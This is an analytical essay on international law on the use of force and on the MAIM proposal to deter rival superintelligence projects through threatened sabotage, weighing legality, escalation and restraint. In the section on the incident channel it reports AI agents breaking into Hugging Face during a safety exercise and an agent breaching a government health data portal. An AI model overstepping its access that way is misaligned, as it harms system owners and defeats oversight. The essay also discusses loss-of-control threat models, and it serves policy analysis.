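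Large wars are so rare that even several quiet decades are weak evidence that war has become less likely. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could rule out chance. Civil war has not declined in the same way. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946, and most were within states.

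These figures cannot isolate the effect of law, because nuclear weapons, American alliances, the end of colonial empires and the growth of trade all came within a few decades of the Charter, and it is impossible to observe the same period without Article 2(4). Nuclear deterrence cannot explain everything, since many small countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally have also kept their territory. But land has also become less valuable compared with factories and skills, which are harder to seize.

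The data on conquest would also leave out the US attacks on Venezuela and Iran, because the United States annexed no part of either country. States may have given up conquest more thoroughly than other uses of force. European governments opposed Trump's threats to take Greenland, a Danish territory, more firmly than they opposed either attack, and in January 2026 he said he would not use force there. Denmark's membership of NATO and nervous financial markets probably helped. Hathaway and Shapiro themselves are less confident than they were, and warned in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article that the norm against force was collapsing.

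### Whether the ban stops great powers

The answer to the third question is mostly no, at least when the target is weak. The United States invaded Grenada, Panama and Iraq, and the Soviet Union and then Russia invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan, Georgia and Ukraine. All of these invaders had a veto in the UN Security Council. Great powers have mostly avoided attacking one another, but fear of nuclear war explains that at least as well as law does.

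Trump told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that he did not need international law and that only his own morality could stop him. D'Alessandra observes in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that many officials and members of Congress also seem to consider international law irrelevant to US actions. In Koh's terms, this is not even compliance. The legal letters came after the bombing, and they show that the government wanted a justification, but not that it would have held back without one.

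The law did affect what help the attackers got. Britain at first cited international law in refusing to support the American attacks on Iran. After an attack on its base in Cyprus, it let American aircraft use British bases, but only for limited defensive action against missile sites Iran was using to strike other countries in the region. The distinction may have been artificial, as Watkin and others argue, since Britain was helping one side of a war either way. Even so, the closest American ally stayed out of the opening attack and gave a legal reason for doing so, although this did not stop the United States from attacking.

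The heaviest penalty came from American voters. The Republicans lost the Senate on 3 November, and Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day, "The reason we lost is the war", according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026). Voters could object to expensive fuel and a long war without caring about the Charter. Trump agreed that the war was the reason for the loss, but said he would "absolutely" do it again.

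## The proposal to deter a rival's superintelligence by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published three months before the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, predicted that great powers would be willing to attack one another's AI projects for much the same reason. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They called this expected standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They think MAIM already exists because large AI projects are easy to sabotage, and they want governments to manage it deliberately.

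### Why a rival would not wait

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a government that falls far behind in AI is in danger whether or not its rival can control the AI it builds. If the rival keeps control, it might invent weapons that cancel nuclear deterrence, for example by locating every missile submarine. If it loses control, the AI could threaten everyone, including countries that stayed out of the race.

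*Superintelligence Strategy* warns mainly of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year, and a small lead could become impossible to overcome. The paper also predicts that rivals will take large risks. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, but officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a chance of ten per cent or more of losing control of the AI.

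Hendrycks and colleagues mention two precedents: Bertrand Russell's support for striking the Soviet Union and American planning to stop China from getting the bomb. These are odd examples for a prediction that states "will not sit by quietly", because the United States let both countries get the bomb. Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria fit better, but neither country could hit back as China or the United States could.

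The three authors reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and nobody could check that the other side had stopped. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a US government commission on China had suggested. They argue that satellites would spot the project, and they doubt China would wait for it to succeed.

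### From spying to bombing

The proposed escalation ladder starts with espionage to learn what a rival is building. The next step is covert sabotage, which slows or spoils the work without revealing who did it. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, physical strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also think defence is impractical, since burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

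To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that governments tell one another how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also proposes putting data centres far from cities and letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. Rivals would agree not to fortify their data centres, an idea modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

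### Would the threat deter anyone?

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. One critic, Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, had written with colleagues that the threat might not deter a determined state, because the state would lose its project whether it gave it up or a rival sabotaged it, and so might as well try. David Abecassis, another critic, made a similar point.

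A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let $V$ be what a state gains by winning the race, $s$ the chance that rivals stop it, $K$ the extra money it spends by racing, and $P$ any punishment beyond the loss of the project. If giving up is worth zero, racing pays when

$$(1-s)V > K + sP$$

Suppose $V$ is 100, $s$ is 0.9 and $K$ is 4. Without further punishment, the state expects to gain 10 at a cost of 4, so it races despite a 90 per cent chance of sabotage. Rivals would have to add a punishment of about 7 to deter it.

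Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which raises $K$, and would face escalating responses, which raise $P$. They add that MAIM could still be useful even if it only pushed the state towards safer methods. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder, where the legal objections are strongest.

Jason Ross Arnold objected that governments cannot easily see how far a rival has progressed, and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Rehman and his colleagues worried that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. Any such race would create fear, but MAIM would make governments more ready to act on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that they expand their means of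 cyberattack and make their willingness to use them common knowledge, which would leave them better prepared to act rashly on a false alarm. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules, but it acknowledges that this technology is speculative.

Critics also complained that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is one, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on the power grid, and nobody has tested where that line is. But recursion may be hard to recognise as it begins. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish it from research in which AI merely helps people, and a laboratory could move gradually from one to the other in a building it has used for years. Abecassis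 thought a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months to years.

Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing when they answer Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's point that a state might not know who had sabotaged it. They reply that MAIM does not depend on knowing, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. But they also want a rival to learn from early sabotage that it has crossed a line, and it will not learn this if its engineers blame the failure on a software bug.

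### Which rungs count as force

International law treats the bottom of the ladder very differently from the top.

| Rung | Is it force under Article 2(4)? | Other rules that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No | No general ban, though spying on another state's territory may breach its sovereignty |
| Covert sabotage | Usually not, unless it causes serious physical damage | Non-intervention and, for many states, sovereignty |
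| Open cyberattack | Probably, if it causes serious physical damage; disputed if it only destroys data or halts work | Non-intervention and, for many states, sovereignty |
| Physical strike | Yes | Lawful only in self-defence or with Security Council approval |
| Wider hostilities | Yes, if military | Non-intervention, if the pressure is economic or political |

Lawyers mostly judge a cyber operation by its effects. In 2012 Koh, then Legal Adviser, said that such an operation would probably count as force if it caused death, injury or significant destruction. Similarly, two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing about AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, think that corrupting China's training data would probably not amount to force.

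Sabotage below that threshold can still be illegal. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters that the other is entitled to decide, such as its economic policy. Corn and Jensen think the legality of sabotage depends largely on its purpose. If the United States meant to dictate what China does, the operation might be coercive, but a carefully designed operation that only slowed Chinese research might be lawful. This is a problem for MAIM because secret sabotage that only causes delay is most likely to be lawful, but deterrence requires the rival to understand that someone wants it to stop.

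States disagree more about whether cyber operations can breach sovereignty. Britain's Attorney General said in 2018 that he saw no rule of sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. France said the next year that a foreign state might breach its sovereignty merely by penetrating French systems without permission. China has long insisted on sovereignty over its own networks, so it would be very unlikely to accept the British view after an attack on one of its laboratories.

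A state may sometimes respond to another state's illegal act with a countermeasure, which is an act short of force that would otherwise be illegal. Corn and Jensen think AI research usually doesn't break any rule against intervention. If they are right, a state could rarely justify sabotaging an AI project as a countermeasure.

Threatening the upper rungs is also a legal problem, because the ICJ held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat of force is illegal if carrying it out would be. Defenders of MAD can say that it threatens only retaliation, which self-defence might cover. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM instead threatens action before any attack, and they compare it to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A public threat to bomb a data centre is therefore harder to defend in law than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

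### Why nobody called Stuxnet force

The best precedent for the middle of the ladder is Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. The 2013 *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, concluded that Stuxnet was a use of force, though its experts disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. Yet Corn and Jensen note that no state has ever claimed Stuxnet was a use of force.

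Governments have not explained their silence, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. Iran played down the damage. Calling the worm an attack would have increased the pressure on Iran to retaliate, and Iran would have had to say who was responsible and produce some evidence. Other governments with their own cyber forces were probably reluctant to define a limit that might later apply to them.

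This resembles the silence after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, when neither side wanted a legal judgment. Such silence shows planners that an attack can destroy equipment in another country without bringing a formal accusation of illegal force, though it does not make the sabotage lawful. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Stuxnet as a model for covert sabotage, and on this evidence the law would do little to discourage a government from copying it.

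A rival might react more strongly to losing its most valuable AI project than Iran did to losing centrifuges it could replace. The rival would also have to decide quickly whether the sabotage was the first step of a larger attack.

### Self-defence without the Charter

In setting out MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss the risk of escalation and note that some covert attacks would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout", but they do not ask whether the attacks would be legal. Rehman and his colleagues later called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", arguing that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it could be a proportionate response. Their reply comes closer to addressing legality but does not mention the UN Charter.

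Hendrycks and Khoja say states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an "imminent threat" to their existence, but Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. A government's lawyers could make a better case with the American argument about Iran, that a state may act at the last effective moment. This argument is stronger for superintelligence than for a nuclear reactor, because a country can still deter an enemy that has built a bomb but might be unable to deter one that has superintelligence.

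But the argument depends on a forecast, and experts' forecasts are decades apart. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people at 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Wang titled an essay in November 2026 "Superintelligence is Arriving". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models will not reach even human-level intelligence. Both a government that wanted to strike and its critics could therefore find a respected expert to support them.

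Supporters of MAIM partly welcome the idea of every state claiming the same right to strike early, because they want the threat to be mutual. But they say a state should expect sabotage if any rival, not just another superpower, thinks its project too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading programmes.

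### "Whoever wins SI wins"

Strategists who write about MAIM describe AI rivalry almost exactly as securitization theory predicts. They treat the recursion as the point of no return and sabotage as the way to escape it. Governments speak less consistently. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States must stay ahead.

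The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general, so Trump's slogan does not show that he expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed in September that President Xi Jinping had agreed to use the term, but China's official text still used "AI".

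He also doesn't usually speak as if national survival were at stake. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen that November, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He mostly treats AI as a prize that regulation could endanger. Bessent sounds more alarmed. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep their lead.

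Others present the technology itself as the threat. Wang's essay warned that people might lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. An audience that agreed with her would have a reason to restrain American laboratories rather than attack Chinese ones.

Some of this is a securitizing move, but there is little sign that audiences have accepted it. No government appears to have asked its voters or allies to support a strike on a data centre. The measures so far are mostly ordinary trade rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, while Nvidia could still sell China a less advanced chip under licence.

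Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change. They compare MAIM to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think that once officials understand superintelligence, it "will not be difficult" to justify, at home and abroad, disrupting a rival's project. The muted response to the attacks on Iran gives their view some support. But allies who stayed quiet when the United States bombed Iran had much less to fear from Iran's retaliation than they would from China's.

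### The incident channel

In September 2026 the two governments took a different approach. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that they had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, they had agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly identical except in what they call the technology.

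Recent accidents had shown why such a channel might help. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. MAIM would make that harder, because it encourages governments to prepare sabotage that looks like an accident. A government that had secretly sabotaged a rival's laboratory would have to lie or confess if the rival called about it.

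In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that for the channel to work, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

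Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China objected to the new chip restrictions on 16 November. At his meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

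The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that mutual vulnerability to sabotage could provide one. The September agreement came without any public threat of sabotage, but it included no inspections or limits on research. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

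## What the cases share, and which restraints could survive a superintelligence scare

If an arms control treaty for AI is as unlikely as Chan thinks, the only restraints on a government frightened by a rival's progress would be those that already exist. Past decisions about using force are the best evidence of how well those restraints work, although none involved anything like superintelligence.

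### Eight decisions side by side

The table compares eight cases in which a government considered attacking something it feared. It omits the ABM Treaty dispute, because nobody was deciding whether to attack, and the seizure of Maduro, because few people thought Venezuela could do the United States comparable harm.

| Case | Feared loss | Time to decide | Clarity of the rule | Secrecy | Lawful alternative | Who could object | Law in the record | Outcome |
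|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1945–54 | Nuclear attack on American cities | Years | High | Private debate, but a war would be public | Containment | Congress, voters | Charter hardly mentioned | No attack |
| Cuba, 1962 | Nearby missiles, lost prestige | Days | High for bombing, low for a blockade | Secret until Kennedy's broadcast | OAS-backed quarantine, though some lawyers thought it illegal | OAS, allies | Lawyers argued before the decision | Quarantine, no air strike |
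| China, 1963–64 | A nuclear-armed China | Nearly two years | High | Officials considered disguised raids | Diplomacy, deterrence | Moscow, allies | Almost none, but a search for pretexts | No attack |
| Osirak, 1981 | An Iraqi bomb | Months | High, unless "imminent" stretches | Secret, then announced | Inspection, diplomacy | Opposition leader; Security Council afterwards | Self-defence claimed | Attack |
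| Syria, 2007 | A Syrian bomb | Months | As for Osirak | Unadmitted for ten years | Inspection | Very few people | No public claim | Attack |
| Iraq, 2003 | Chemical, biological or nuclear attack | Months | Disputed, because of old resolutions | Open | More inspections | Legislatures, Security Council, Turkey | Prominent throughout | Invasion |
| Ukraine, 2022 | NATO in Ukraine, by Putin's account | Months | High | Denied, but American intelligence exposed it | Negotiation | Almost nobody in Russia | Article 51 cited that morning | Invasion |
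| Iran, 2025–26 | An Iranian bomb | Months | As for Osirak | Secret planning, open attack | Negotiation | Congress, allies | Article 51 letters afterwards | Attacks, then war |

Fear of retaliation fits the outcomes best. None of the four countries that were attacked (Iraq twice) had nuclear weapons or a nuclear power committed to fighting for it. The United States twice held back from attacking Soviet forces, which could have done terrible damage in return. The exception is China, which had no bomb when President Johnson decided not to attack it.

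The clarity of the law predicts much less, since Russia broke the rule where it was clearest. The time officials have to decide doesn't predict much either. Kennedy's advisers had only days and spent a morning on the law, while the officials who planned against China had nearly two years and barely mentioned it. One difference is that government lawyers had already studied the Cuban question in August and September, before anyone had photographed a missile site.

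Every government in the table also had some alternative to attacking. Kennedy's was unusual because it immediately stopped further deliveries. Inspections in Iraq and talks with Iran could have produced results only over months, and the attackers would not wait. Objectors had influence only over what the attacker needed from them. Turkey's parliament closed the northern route into Iraq, so the invasion came from the south.

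Eight chosen cases are very weak statistical evidence. If five of the eight governments had been picked at random to attack, the two that faced a nuclear-armed opponent (counting the Soviet Union as one in both cases) would both have held back about one time in nine. The cases are also famous ones, and governments that never considered attacking leave no record of deliberations to study. All three examples of restraint are American and date from before 1965, while all five attacks came after 1980, so the country or the period could explain the difference as easily as fear of retaliation.

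### The scenario

Suppose the leaders of a nuclear-armed great power believe a nuclear-armed rival will have superintelligence within months. Some of their own experts agree, while others see ordinary progress and a lot of boasting.

Disagreement of this kind is likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, so governments will reach different conclusions about who is ahead. They also give reasons to doubt that a scare would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power fighting another over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba, especially if the rival's AI systems were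 clearly improving themselves very fast.

Specialists disagree widely on how likely this is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the range and *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND, at the low end.

Patell and Guest also separate three beliefs behind the fear. The leaders must think that AI could give one country a decisive advantage over all others, that the rival is on course to get it, and that the rival would use it to threaten their country's survival. If they consider the first belief about two-thirds likely, and each of the others equally likely given those before it, the chance that all three are true is about 0.3. That is the value of $q$, the probability of disaster, in the decision rule applied to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.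 Greater doubt about any of these beliefs lowers $q$.

The leaders may also exaggerate what they stand to lose. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure that advanced AI could cancel nuclear deterrence. Warheads are simple devices that hackers cannot reach directly, and seawater limits how well any sensor can pick up the sound of a submarine. They argue that if deterrence holds, a United States that lost the race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

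### An open attack

The managerial model relies on questioning that takes months or years, and a frightened government would think it had no time. The law would still be ambiguous, but lawyers could use that ambiguity either way. Kennedy's lawyers used it to justify a blockade. Today's lawyers could argue that the right of self-defence begins at the last chance to stop a superintelligence. They would also have fewer mild measures to suggest. Export controls on chips are the closest equivalent to a quarantine, but they do little against a rival that already has the chips it needs for the next few months.

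Franck's compliance pull would probably have more effect on the attacker's allies than on the attacker. The attacker's leaders could accept that the ban on bombing other countries is clear and properly made, and still think survival outweighs it. Their allies would gain less from the attack and might suffer in the retaliation. In 2026 Britain stayed out of the opening attack on Iran and gave a legal reason. Japan and South Korea would have much stronger motives than Britain had to refuse the use of their bases for an attack on China, and the law would give them a respectable way to refuse. Losing the bases could make the attack harder, but an attacker with submarines and long-range missiles might manage without them.

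Koh's process works only if the plan is public and some body can refuse something in time, and a surprise attack meets neither condition. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress strengthen its control over decisions to use force, but warn that the wording would matter. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. An attack by software or drones could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Government lawyers and senior officers would still take part in the decision, and one of them could insist on a legal opinion. Admiral Boyce did so before the invasion of Iraq and got the answer he needed within days.

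Reputation would restrain leaders much less if they doubted there would be a future in which to use it. They might care more about the hostile alliances Blandford describes, because those would take away the security they were attacking to protect.

The belief that a decent country doesn't start wars by surprise would also be weaker than in 1950. Much of the horror at the idea then came from the prospect of killing millions of Soviet civilians. A night attack on a remote data centre might kill a few dozen people, and someone who would have rejected an atomic war could accept such an attack. Advocates could also call the rival's project an act of aggression, as Hendrycks and Khoja come close to doing. The belief would mainly deter leaders from preparing an attack in public.

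Securitization requires an audience that accepts the emergency. Many people would resist a claim about superintelligence as far-fetched, but the audience could be very small. Bush and Blair sought legislative approval for an invasion that took months of visible preparation. A missile strike might need only the agreement of a few ministers and generals, in either Washington or Beijing. The generals would have to plan for the retaliation, so their resistance could matter more than the public's.

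### Covert sabotage

Secrecy weakens nearly all these restraints further. A government that expects to escape blame does not need allied bases, a vote or a public justification. Covert sabotage that does no serious physical damage also usually falls outside the legal ban on force.

Some domestic oversight would remain. Patell and Guest explain that an American president must normally inform the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, he can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress. If he gives no advance notice, he must explain himself afterwards "in a timely fashion", and Congress and the White House have disagreed about what that means. Members who object cannot easily do so in public without exposing the operation.

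The practical limits are probably more important. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to a saved version. In war games about AI rivalry, he has often seen the American and Chinese teams secretly sabotage each other. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game may behave differently from governments.

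Law therefore restrains sabotage less than any other kind of attack, but sabotage may also achieve the least. A government that gains only a few weeks from it may then try something more violent. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a crisis without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win a war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats it as an open question how far an attack on a country's AI infrastructure would escalate, because governments have not made their red lines clear.

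### The decision rule again

Under the rule used for Ukraine, a selfish government strikes if

$$q \times e \times S - C > \frac{p \times L}{1 - d}$$

As before, $S$ is the feared loss, $q$ is its probability, $e$ is the share of it that a strike would avert, and $C$ is the strike's direct cost. The chance of blame is $p$, the yearly loss of reputation is $L$, and the weight given to later years is $d$. In the table, $q$ is 0.3 and $L$ is 12 throughout, and $p$ is 1 in every row except the last.

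| Situation | $S$ | $e$ | $C$ | $d$ | Gain from striking | Reputational cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threat | 1,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 100 | 120 | Hold back |
| Superintelligence scare | 10,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 1,450 | 120 | Strike |
| Scare, and later years seem doubtful | 10,000 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 1,450 | 24 | Strike |
| Strike does little, heavy retaliation | 10,000 | 0.05 | 400 | 0.9 | −250 | 120 | Hold back |
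| Strike does little, light retaliation | 10,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.9 | 100 | 120 | Hold back |
| The same, but later years seem doubtful | 10,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 24 | Strike |
| The same in secret, with $p$ at 0.5 and $d$ back at 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.9 | 100 | 60 | Strike |

When the feared loss rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the gain rises from 100 to 1,450. An $L$ of 12 is then no longer enough to deter, and $L$ would have to exceed 145. If leaders also doubt that later years will matter, they lose 24 instead of 120 from the same $L$ of 12.

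But these gains depend on a strike removing half the danger, which is doubtful. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If a strike averts only a twentieth of the danger and retaliation does 400 in damage, the attacker expects a net loss of 250 and would hold back even if no law existed.

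Law can decide whether a government strikes only in a narrow range of cases, where the strike would do little and retaliation would be light. If the strike averted 5 per cent of the danger, the gain would be 100 and the reputational damage 120, as with the ordinary threat, so the government would hold back. At 6 per cent the gain would be 130, and the government would strike.

Everything therefore depends on $e$ and $C$, and leaders would have to guess both. If a nuclear war would be as bad as the loss they fear, a $C$ of 400 corresponds to a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war, and a $C$ of 50 to a chance of half a per cent. Nobody can tell those probabilities apart in a crisis. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that leaders might persuade themselves of the lower probability by reasoning that a limited attack would stay limited because the victim would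 also want to avoid nuclear war.

There is also reason to doubt the pessimism about later years. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 0.3 also believes there is at least a 70 per cent chance that life will go on and other governments will remember what his country did. If a strike averts a twentieth of the danger and he counts later years only in the cases where his country survives, the 120 falls to about 86. It falls to 24 only if he is much more frightened than his own estimate justifies. But even 86 is too little to outweigh a gain of 100, and $L$ would have to be about 14 to deter him.

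The rule makes other assumptions that probably matter. It treats the whole of $L$ as a penalty for breaking the law, although much of the reaction to Russia came from fear of its army. It keeps $L$ the same as the stakes rise, which Guzman would dispute. It leaves out anyone who would refuse to strike on principle. And it compares striking now only with doing nothing, although a government facing contested evidence could also wait a month for better information. Waiting could be worth a great deal if the government had some way to get that information.

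### What governments could arrange beforehand

Kennedy's lawyers were useful in October partly because they had started work in August. Governments worried about a future scare could also prepare before it begins. Most proposals for doing so would change one of the quantities in the rule.

The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing is meant to provide agreed notice, which could lower $q$ by ruling out false alarms. A good precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk a war. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that possible AI incidents include accidents during research and deliberate attacks. Notice is best suited to accidents. It would not oblige a government to announce that its laboratories were about to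 build a superintelligence, which is what the rival would most want to know.

Inspection could, in principle, answer that question. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors spent years stationed outside a missile plant in each other's country, checking what came out. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over members' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. Missiles are large and easy to recognise, but a data centre looks much the same from the air whatever its computers are doing. Patell and Guest add that a government would have to prove both that its known AI systems were harmless and that it had no secret ones. Proving the latter might mean letting a rival track much of the country's computing power.

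Abecassis sees a further problem with using threats of sabotage to win inspections. A government cannot aim the threat at dangerous projects until inspectors have told it which projects are dangerous. He would prefer limits on things that are easier to watch, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. Those limits would give more warning but would also delay useful AI. Inspection agreements can also end before they are needed. The United States left Open Skies in 2020, and Russia followed the next year.

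Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. India and Pakistan made a similar promise in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, though fear of nuclear retaliation alone might explain that. In the ABM Treaty, another precedent, each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check on it.

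A pledge like this could cover sabotage that falls short of force, which Article 2(4) mostly does not prohibit. It would therefore raise $L$ for covert operations, provided the victim could identify the saboteur. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so he also wants each to disperse, conceal and harden its AI systems and to keep the ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI systems more resilient, without trying to slow AI progress. These measures would lower $e$ and raise $C$. They conflict with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. A rival might also see a newly hardened data centre as proof that a race had begun.

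Patell and Guest want the United States, as a builder of powerful AI, to lower a rival's estimate of $q$ by showing that it would not use the technology to threaten other countries' survival. They find that promises alone would achieve little. A country with a decisive advantage might no longer care what others thought of it, so the penalty for breaking its promise could become "negligible". Its intentions might also change once it had the power to act on new ones.

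One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips on its own territory, without bombing anyone's data centre. Like the quarantine of Cuba, this would give governments an immediate response short of an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Corn and Jensen write that an action a state has consented to does not violate Article 2(4). Governments could in theory agree beforehand that others may disable certain computers, although lawyers would argue about whether that consent still held if a government changed its mind. Patell and Guest admit that such schemes are far outside current policy, and that a country with powerful AI might simply take its chips back by force.

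### Whether it is reckless to promise restraint

Many strategists would think it irresponsible to give up the option of attacking. If superintelligence could end a country's independence, a government that had promised not to interfere would depend on a rival's honesty for its survival. A dishonest rival would keep developing it in secret while the honest government kept its promise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call treaties without verification "toothless" and expect states to break them unless someone threatens force.

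A promise not to interfere could also protect a project that endangers everybody. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. As Abecassis recounts, he wanted the countries that joined the halt to be willing to bomb a data centre in a country that did not. That country would not have consented to the attack, so the attackers would need either Security Council authority, which China and the United States can each veto, or a claim of self-defence.

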